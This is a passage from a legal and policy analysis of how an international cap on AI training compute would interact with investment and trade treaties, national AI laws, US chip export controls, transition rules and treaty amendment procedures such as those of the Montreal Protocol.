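More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force. Most let foreign investors bring arbitration claims against a host government that takes their property without compensation or treats them unfairly. If a compute cap left a data centre idle, its foreign owner could bring such a claim without any government's support. The sums could be large, since 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give.

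The claims would be weaker than that figure suggests. To show that a regulation amounts to expropriation, an investor normally has to prove that the investment lost almost all its value. Many owners could still rent out their chips to run existing models, which the MIRI draft allows. Tribunals also give governments considerable room to regulate for public welfare. In 2016 a tribunal dismissed a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Uruguay over health warnings and packaging rules. An owner would have a better case if the government had specifically promised not to restrict its data centre.

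A security clause may only partly protect a government from investors' claims. In 2011 India cancelled a contract for satellite spectrum, and Mauritian investors in the company that held the contract brought a claim. A tribunal decided in 2016 that the investment treaty's security clause covered the roughly 60% of the spectrum that India needed for its military, but that India had to pay compensation for the rest. A government that shut down a data centre partly for safety and partly to help a local competitor could expect similar scrutiny. Many older investment treaties have no security clause.

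The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, so their companies could not use this route directly. They might own a foreign data centre through a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty. But an owner that sets up the subsidiary only once a dispute is foreseeable may be too late. In 2015 another tribunal rejected a claim by Philip Morris against Australia for that reason.

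Investment tribunals usually award money rather than order a government to repeal a law, so investment treaties would make a cap more expensive but would not block it. Wealthy states could afford the compensation, but a smaller state that had attracted large foreign data centres might refuse to join unless other parties shared the cost.

### Trade secrets and inspection

An inspector who checks a training run may see how a company builds its models. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property requires members to let companies stop others from obtaining, disclosing or using their secrets in a manner "contrary to honest commercial practices". A government inspection is not obviously such a practice, so this rule would probably not prevent one, though a leak to a competitor would be a much more serious problem.

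Some regional agreements are stricter. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, a government may not make a company from another member country give access to its source code as a condition of selling its software. A regulatory body "of a Party" may still require the code for a specific inspection if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. An American regulator would fit that exception, but an international inspectorate might not, and a Chinese inspector clearly would not. The American regulator could examine the code and tell foreign inspectors only whether the company had complied. The inspectors would then have to trust the regulator, which may defeat the purpose of international inspection.

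Much of this conflict is avoidable, because inspectors who measure power use, chip activity and total operations may not need to see source code. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed annex on handling confidential information and lets companies shield sensitive equipment unrelated to compliance. The MIRI draft requires the technical body's findings to be passed unfiltered to the United States and China, which makes the conflict worse than necessary.

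### The Council of Europe convention

A compute cap would probably conflict little with the Council of Europe's AI convention, because the two regulate different things. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that parties must prevent AI systems from undermining democratic institutions, and that the transparency rules include identifying AI-generated content. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that measures must reflect how likely and how severe a harm is.

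The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties or address the risks in another way. The convention largely exempts research and development done before a system is available for use, which would include most training runs. It sets no limit on training compute, so a state could obey both the cap and the convention. Conflict is more likely over details, such as an inspector's access to personal data or restrictions on publishing research.

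The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It still appears to be gathering support. The signatories include the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Ukraine. The European Parliament backed EU membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, which left the final decision to the Council of the EU, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. When North Macedonia signed, its government still had to work out what ratification would require and align its national law, the Macedonian news site Meta.mk reported.

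### Chip and technology partnerships

The conflict between A, B and C arises only if A's promise to C is legally binding, and many recent technology partnerships are not binding. The technology agreement that the United States and Britain signed in September 2025 is a memorandum of understanding that creates no legal obligations. The American-led declaration on AI supply chains is also only a political commitment.

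The AI partnership that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025 is closer to the example. Press reports put the planned imports at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. But the two governments presented the partnership as a framework for cooperation, and no published treaty appears to oblige the United States to approve the sales. If the United States stopped the sales to comply with a compute cap, the UAE would have strong political grounds to object but probably a weak legal claim.

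A document can be legally binding whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. The Court looked at what the text committed the two governments to do. Officials who want a chip partnership to remain non-binding should say so in the text.

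A customer in the UAE may have a binding private contract with Nvidia even if neither government has any obligation to the other. Such contracts often excuse the seller from delivering if it cannot obtain an export licence, which would leave the customer without chips and perhaps without compensation.

### What careful drafting can achieve

The parties to a compute cap can avoid many of these conflicts by stating how the cap relates to older agreements. Their options differ mainly in what they can do about a state that has not agreed to the cap.

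| Remedy | Between the states that accept it | Against a state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Priority clause | The cap overrides older treaties between them | No effect on its rights |
| Savings clause | Older treaties continue to apply in full | Preserves its rights, but may leave a gap in the embargo |
| Duty to renegotiate | Each must seek release from conflicting promises | It can refuse or demand a price |
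| Waiver under the older treaty | Suspends the conflicting duty | Can bind it if the older treaty allows waivers by majority |

A priority clause works best when it is specific. The International Law Commission advises states to make such clauses refer to particular provisions and, where appropriate, to link them to a way of settling disputes. The North American Free Trade Agreement named environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions would prevail over its own rules. A new trade agreement could name a treaty capping training compute in the same way.

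A savings clause is safer for a state with many existing commitments but could undermine the cap. If the clause preserved every older treaty, A could keep sending chips to C for years, and other governments might hurry to sign supply treaties before the cap took effect. A narrower clause could preserve only named treaties or allow deliveries only for a limited time.

Negotiators who cannot agree sometimes combine both approaches. The preamble of the UN biosafety protocol states that the protocol does not change rights under existing agreements, then adds that this does not make it subordinate to them. Each side could claim success, but the text left the conflict with trade law unresolved.

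Requiring parties to renegotiate is a more honest way to handle their promises to outsiders. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires a party with conflicting obligations to a non-party to take immediate steps to be released from them. EU law goes further. It preserves the rights of outside states under treaties that a country made before joining, but requires the country to remove any conflict with EU law. In 2000 the EU's highest court ruled that Portugal had to end a shipping agreement with Angola because Portugal had failed to renegotiate it. Portugal could do so lawfully because the agreement allowed it to withdraw. If A's treaty with C had no such provision, A might have to pay C or wait until the five years were over.

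Only a waiver can remove a right from a state that objects, because that state accepted the waiver procedure when it joined the older treaty. WTO members can waive an obligation in exceptional circumstances by a three-quarters majority, or 125 of the 166 members. In 2003 they granted a waiver close to what a chip embargo would need, and they have renewed it several times. It lets members ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds.

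A waiver for chips would be much harder to obtain. WTO members normally decide by consensus, and far more of them want advanced chips than had an interest in trading uncertified diamonds. Even a successful waiver would suspend only WTO rules, so investment treaties and A's separate promise to C would still apply. Governments negotiating supply agreements now could easily avoid a conflict like the one with A's promise by adding a clause that lets either side stop deliveries if a later international agreement on AI requires it.

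## National laws and policies already in force

A government can change its own laws whenever its legislature agrees, but it needs another state's consent to be released from a promise to that state. Conflicts between a compute cap and national law are therefore easier to remove than conflicts between treaties. They still matter because a state can breach the cap even when its courts apply national law correctly.

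### Treaty and statute in national courts

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its internal law to justify breaching a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception when a government consented to the treaty in obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. If an American court let a developer finish a training run above the cap, the developer would be protected under American law, but the United States would still be answerable to the other parties.

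An international obligation can bind a country even if its own courts don't have to apply it, as happened in a dispute over consular rights. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners because officials had not told them of their right to consular help. In *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008, the US Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the country internationally but held that American courts did not have to apply it. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

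The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it works as domestic law without further legislation. The main rule of the MIRI draft is probably not self-executing, because each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the thresholds, which reads as a promise to pass a law. Until Congress passed one, a developer could probably exceed the thresholds without breaking American law.

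Giving the cap the rank of a treaty would not protect it from a later Congress. If a self-executing treaty and a federal statute conflict, courts apply whichever came later, though they first try to read the statute as consistent with the treaty. In 1987 Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's offices, although a 1947 agreement with the United Nations protected its mission in New York. A federal judge let the mission stay open because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the agreement. If Congress did clearly override the cap, for instance by ordering the Pentagon to train a model above it "notwithstanding any treaty", the courts would follow the statute.

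A self-executing treaty, or a federal law that implements a treaty, prevails over conflicting state law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, rejecting Missouri's claim that only the state could regulate the birds. But in 2014 the Court held that the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to take over ordinary state policing. A law implementing a compute cap should therefore name the state rules it displaces.

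Agreements that the European Union concludes rank above its ordinary legislation, including the AI Act, so EU courts would try to interpret the Act consistently with an agreed cap on training compute. China's constitution does not specify whether treaties or statutes take precedence. Some Chinese laws give treaties priority in the fields those laws cover, but China would almost certainly need new legislation or regulations to impose a new prohibition on companies.

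### Existing compute thresholds

Laws in the EU, California and New York already use training compute to trigger duties rather than bans. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

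California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law uses the same threshold, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

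All three thresholds are above the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft, so that cap would leave the laws with no new models to regulate:

| Treaty cap | New models under the EU's duties | New models under California's and New York's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | None | None |
| 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| 10^27 FLOP | Those between 10^25 and 10^27 | Those between 10^26 and 10^27 |

The table shows no legal conflict, since a developer that stays below the cap breaks none of the three laws. But with a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, the laws' strictest duties would still apply to older models in use and not to the newest ones, which might be more capable because of better algorithms. Legislators could close this gap by lowering the laws' thresholds to match the treaty's monitored threshold. The Commission can also designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

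Further training that the treaty allows could trigger the EU's duties for an existing model for the first time. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, and Scher and colleagues would let a developer add up to 10^23 FLOP to an existing model. With approval, a model that took 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP before the agreement could therefore reach 1.005 × 10^25 FLOP afterwards, which is above the Act's 10^25 threshold.

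China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Regulators can then examine how the company trained the model. But merely publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may not count as offering a service. A laboratory that trained a very large model and kept it private could also fall outside the rules. China would therefore probably need a new law covering training itself, whatever cap on compute it accepted.

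### A minimum standard or a uniform rule

A treaty can set minimum restrictions and let parties adopt stricter ones, or it can hold all parties to a uniform rule. The Montreal Protocol expressly allows parties to control ozone-depleting chemicals more strictly than it requires. If a treaty capped training compute in the same way, the EU could set a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP and California could keep its reporting rules. A uniform rule would require the EU to allow training up to the treaty's cap, and might require California to drop reporting requirements that the treaty did not include.

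The MIRI draft appears to set minimum restrictions that national laws can exceed. It allows runs below 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval from the CTB", the agreement's technical body, but does not say that national authorities must also exempt them. A company could still argue that the clause gives it a right to train. Adding a sentence that preserves stricter national laws would rule out that argument.

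Developers have a fair argument for uniformity, since a company working in several countries would face one set of procedures. In the United States, the choice would also become part of an existing dispute over state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge these laws, and a uniform treaty rule would give the federal government a much better basis for overriding them. Senators from California and New York might then oppose a treaty even if they supported its cap.

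It seems better to let countries set stricter caps than the agreement requires, because a stricter national cap does not endanger anyone else. But every country should count operations the same way, because inspectors cannot verify a shared limit if each country's records use a different unit. Under the MIRI draft, operations count at their 16-bit equivalent or as the actual number performed, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a 32-bit run of 6 × 10^23 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal. California counts the same run as 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

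### American chip export controls

Export controls on chips are the hardest national policy to fit with a compute cap, because the United States aims them mainly at China, whose consent the cap needs. The United States could keep the controls, lift them in exchange for concessions, or redirect them under the treaty to put pressure on countries that have not joined.

The Commerce Department extended its export controls on advanced chips on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but many rented them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences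 for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if suppliers report the shipments.

The rule covers the use of chips as well as their sale. If a foreign data centre starts serving a restricted company above the limit, it needs authorisation for chips it has already installed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers computing used to train models for restricted companies, so a customer from an unrestricted country cannot avoid it by training a model and passing it on to such a company.

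#### Keeping the controls

The bureau says it wants to stop restricted companies from training or running advanced models that could help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. A compute cap limits only training, so the United States could argue that most of the bureau's reasons would still apply under one. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip that China could buy under licence.

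Some Americans who want to slow AI development also want tighter export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises their view that the United States can risk slowing its own laboratories only if China slows down at the same time. A treaty with reliable inspections would achieve this, but it needs China's agreement. Export controls slow China without its agreement, which appeals to anyone who doubts that inspections would work.

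China wants the controls lifted. Its Commerce Ministry said the November rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. The ministry also threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). China seems unlikely to accept inspectors in its data centres while the United States still refuses to let it fill them with advanced chips. An agreement that left the controls untouched would probably have to offer China something else of similar value.

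#### Trading them away

The controls are valuable enough to bargain with. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips.

How long that value will last depends on China's own chip makers. Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies:

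| Projected American advantage | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls relaxed in deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Controls strictly enforced | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures are scenarios, and the gap between the columns shows how uncertain they are. But they suggest that strict enforcement would more than triple the American advantage in 2030 if Chinese production falls short, and increase it by only about two-thirds if it doesn't. In the second case, the United States would have less to offer just when China's progress made an agreement more urgent. Bessent said that China was already ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own supply, although he thought China was many years behind.

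The more immediate danger for a compute cap is that Washington will trade away its chip controls. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to earlier chip controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China has extended its suspension of that ban to 27 January 2027. Chips and minerals are already part of one negotiation, and a deal trading one for the other would not need to mention training.

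Trump has made similar trades before. In 2018, according to Frankel's opinion article *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick*, Trump worked to lift a ban on the Chinese company ZTE and offered to intervene in the prosecution of a Huawei executive to help a trade deal. His administration is also divided. Commerce issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* quotes Trump saying he understood "both sides" and that acting could cause a "blow-up with China".

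If the export controls become part of an AI agreement, suspending them in stages would be safer than repealing them. The United States could license a quantity of chips each time China opened a group of data centres to inspectors, and send the chips only to those sites. China would want protection too, since an American president could stop the licences after the inspectors had seen everything. The treaty could let China suspend inspections if the deliveries stopped.

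Congress may limit what a president can offer. An analyst told The Straits Times that Democrats won both houses in November and are signalling that they will press for stricter controls. The administration can relax a regulation by itself, but it can waive controls required by statute only if the statute allows it. A new statute would also prevail in American courts over an earlier treaty that promised China chips.

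#### Turning them on non-parties

In principle, the United States could keep the November rule but replace its list of restricted countries with a list of non-parties to the agreement. The rule's provisions on who is renting the chips, and for whom, would be useful in any embargo. WTO law would still limit how the parties treated non-parties that obeyed the cap.

The November rule's threshold would need to be lower for the rule to enforce the cap. The rule applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, supplies a restricted company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of chip power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this threshold as notably low, but it equals about 758 H100s at the MIRI draft's rating of 15,824 units each. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP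 in about 39 days, so a non-party could rent that much without triggering the rule and still break the cap. MIRI's own hardware limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 47 times lower.

The exemption for American-owned companies would also be hard to keep, because countries such as Singapore or Brazil would expect the same treatment as the United States if they joined the agreement. But a treaty would answer part of China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, because each party would agree to the rules that applied on its territory.

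American law may also need strengthening. WilmerHale notes that the bureau previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export under its rules. The bureau supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court decided that the 2018 export control law did not authorise the whole rule, a treaty that relied on the rule would have a gap. Congress could grant that authority in the law implementing the cap.

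### The White House accord

The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 raises none of these legal problems. No other state is a party to it, so it is not a treaty, and Congress did not pass it, so it is not a statute. A later American negotiator could accept stricter audits or a compute cap without breaking it, the president who signed it could abandon it, and a company could not cite it as a defence.

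The accord may still have some legal effect on the companies, because American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices. A company that advertised its compliance but skipped the promised audits might face a claim. The accord could also affect the politics of a treaty, since an administration could argue that the companies already police themselves. That argument would not reassure China, which has no role in checking them.

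### Models, training runs and data centres that already exist

A compute cap must also specify how to treat models trained before it took effect. The MIRI draft allows their continued use but counts any further training as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP. Under that cap, OpenAI could add only about 2% to the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B.

This rule's wording leaves a loophole. The cap applies to each post-training run, and the draft's definition of a training run does not say whether successive runs on one model are added together. If they are not, a developer could do a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP, almost 10^24 in total, without needing approval. Inspectors might notice this at a monitored site, but it would be simpler to copy the EU and California, which count later training towards a model's total.

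Training runs already under way when the agreement takes effect are harder to handle. The MIRI draft requires a party that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it, and only the technical body can let it resume. Suppose a run has used 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the day the agreement takes effect. The developer may add only 10^23 FLOP if the partly trained model counts as an AI "created before" that day, but may continue to a total of 10^24 FLOP if it does not. Lawyers could defend either reading, so the treaty should specify which one applies. It should also specify what happens to the partly trained weights of a halted run, since a developer that kept them could later resume in secret.

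Letting every run finish would reward developers for starting the largest runs they could afford between the treaty's announcement and its entry into force. An earlier cut-off, such as the date of signature, would remove most of that incentive. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, so the parties could freeze large new runs as soon as they signed.

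Transition periods in national laws vary widely. The AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 two years to comply. The November export rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence and allows 30 days for shipments already on their way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule leaves unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A treaty could avoid this ambiguity by listing the data centres and contracts that its transition covers.

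Data centres under construction resemble the unfinished warships discussed at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. The United States wanted Japan to scrap the battleship *Mutsu* as incomplete, but Japan insisted that it was finished. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The treaty also let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers.

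A half-built data centre is easier to convert than a battlecruiser, because chips bought for training can also run existing models. Under the MIRI draft, the owner could finish building it if inspectors monitored it. An owner that had borrowed expecting to train frontier models would lose money and might seek compensation. The other parties would worry more that the site could return to large-scale training within days if the agreement collapsed, so they would have good reason to install monitoring equipment before the chips arrived, when installation is cheapest.

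## Changing the thresholds and amending the treaty

A transition clause sets only the initial level of a cap on training compute. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so a fixed cap gradually permits models its drafters meant to prohibit. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and ordinary treaty amendments are probably too slow for that. Faster procedures exist, but they take some decisions away from national governments and legislatures.

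### How a fixed cap drifts

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of g each year. To hold capability constant, the cap after t years must be:

cap = 10^24 / g^t FLOP

At g = 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the cap would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years and to 4.1 × 10^21 after five, which is below the MIRI draft's monitored threshold of 10^22. If the parties had left the cap unchanged, a developer could by then reach the capability they originally prohibited in a run that needs no approval. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored site, would finish that run in about a week.

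The hardware limit would also have to fall over time. At the same rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to one after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to drop to eight, which would offset less than eight months of progress. If progress continued long enough, a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible by then.

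Miotti anticipated the problem in 2023 and proposed a conference at least once a year to review the cap. Each annual conference would have to cut the cap by two-thirds at g = 3, or by 94% at g = 16.

### Estimates of the rate

Researchers call this effect algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it. Their estimates of g vary widely:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time until the cap is ten times too high | Cap needed after two years |
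|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 59 months | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3 times | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 12 months | 10^22 FLOP |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |

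The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. That study covered only pre-training, the initial run in which a model learns from a large body of data. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026), a survey of the evidence, reports that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same central figure in 2025, with a range of 2 to 40. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3, but it uses the falling price of running models, so it supports the training figure only indirectly. The estimate diplomats are perhaps most likely to see is the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which rests on a 2024 study and is therefore older than most of the estimates in the table.

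The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common capability scale and compares their scores with their training compute and release dates. Its results for three model families ranged from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly later developers match a capability that someone has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated this rate at several capability levels, fitting a line for each level through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs.

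The median rate across MIRI's capability levels was 16× per year, and the individual levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000×. A weighted average gave about 60×, but that figure depends heavily on the most extreme level and falls to about 25× without it. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models known for wasting compute had driven the result. When the author removed them, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but forecast that the minimum compute needed to reach one benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

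Catch-up seems the more relevant rate for a compute cap. The cap fails once someone can reproduce a dangerous capability in a permitted run, even by copying a larger model, and the MIRI draft leaves the larger models in use. Ho, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. On that range, a cap could become ten times too high in anywhere from seven months to more than three years, so negotiators cannot be confident in any schedule they choose now.

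### Whether the agreement would slow the drift

A cap that stopped training runs from growing might itself slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested improvements one at a time and found that the most important ones save more compute in larger training runs. They estimate that at small scales, all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100, compared with the 22,000 reported in earlier work. That is a factor of at most about 1.5 a year instead of 2.5. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that measured progress would have been much slower if training runs had not kept growing. The low estimate in the table, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is consistent with this. It puts progress at about 1.6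 times a year when data and model size stay the same.

Basing a cap on this evidence would be risky. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with up to about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, and they did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

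Restricting research is the more direct approach. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances general AI capabilities, and would limit training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. If these measures slowed progress so that each year brought only six months' worth of the old gains, every interval in the table would double. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also says the restrictions could fail if researchers moved to uncooperative countries, governments refused to open classified programmes to inspectors, or AI systems did the research themselves.

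The agreement would at least make the drift easier to measure. According to Ho, the estimates are so uncertain mainly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. The MIRI draft would require them to report it for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and the agreement's technical body could test the resulting models. If models trained with the same compute scored higher each year, the technical body could estimate g directly for permitted training, though it would learn much less about secret runs.

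### How long amendments take

States usually ratify an amendment in the same way as the original treaty, so it goes back to the same legislatures. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol is a fairly successful example. In October 2016, the protocol's parties agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but strongly warm the climate. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications and took effect 26 months later, in January 2019. A compute cap would have become more than ten times too high over those 26 months if g = 3.

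The critical states took longer to join. China joined the Kigali Amendment in June 2021 and the United States in October 2022, six years after its adoption. At g = 3, six years of drift amounts to a factor of 729. Industry had little to do with the American delay, since many American manufacturers supported the amendment. The Senate eventually approved it by 69 votes to 27.

Other amendments have fared worse. In December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol agreed on new emission limits for 2013 to 2020. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

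### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol also has a faster procedure for changing the limits on chemicals that it already controls:

1. A party proposes an adjustment, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the parties meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
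3. The treaty's depositary, the UN official who keeps its records, notifies every party. Six months later the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it, and nobody has to ratify it.

In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 1998. An adjustment in 1990 required them to stop by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. At the same 1990 meeting, the parties also adopted an amendment to cover additional chemicals. The adjustment took effect in about eight months, and the amendment in 25 months.

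The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is the best precedent for lowering a compute cap, because an adjustment changes the limit itself. A similar procedure would not let the parties to a compute agreement add a new kind of limit, such as one on the compute used to run models. The Montreal parties needed the Kigali Amendment for the same reason, since the protocol did not yet control hydrofluorocarbons. They have also had advantages that a compute agreement would lack. Expert panels gave them assessments that most governments accepted, and companies were already selling substitutes. As far as the record shows, they have always reached consensus on adjustments, so nobody knows how a large country would react to one it had voted against.

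### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Shipping treaties now treat a government's silence on an amendment as acceptance. Under the earlier 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only when two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances. Most governments had no objection to the changes but did not get round to the paperwork.

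The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for its technical rules. After at least six months' notice, two-thirds of the parties voting in a committee of the International Maritime Organization can adopt an amendment. They set a deadline for objections, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline, except for the parties that objected. The security rules for ships and ports that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 entered into force about 19 months after they were adopted.

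Two features of this procedure would cause trouble for a compute cap. First, a state can exempt itself from a change by objecting to it. This matters more for a compute cap than for lifeboat standards, because one large holdout could defeat the cap. Second, if blocking a change took objections from states with half of the world's compute, instead of half of its shipping tonnage, the United States could block any change alone, while China would need many allies.

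Tacit acceptance also shifts political conflict to the adoption vote. In October 2025, governments were due to use this procedure to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with measures such as visa restrictions and port fees, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

### Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

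The Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to amend. A majority of all the parties must vote in favour at a special conference, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. But the convention has a simpler procedure for changing administrative and technical matters in its annexes, including the lists of chemicals that states must declare.

The head of the organisation that implements the convention has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, and its Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends the change and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change counts as approved. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority. An approved change binds all parties after another 180 days, so the process takes about a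 year if nobody objects.

The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals to the lists after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal that October, and Russia submitted its own. After an objection, the full conference agreed on revised versions of both in November 2019. Despite a bitter dispute, the changes took effect in June 2020, only 20 months after the three-country proposal.

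Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes. The comparison fits the monitored threshold better than the cap. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, so the new entries changed what states had to declare and open to inspection. In a compute agreement, the cap largely defines the prohibition, so a state could reasonably insist that lowering it tenfold is more than a technical change.

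### MIRI's two procedures

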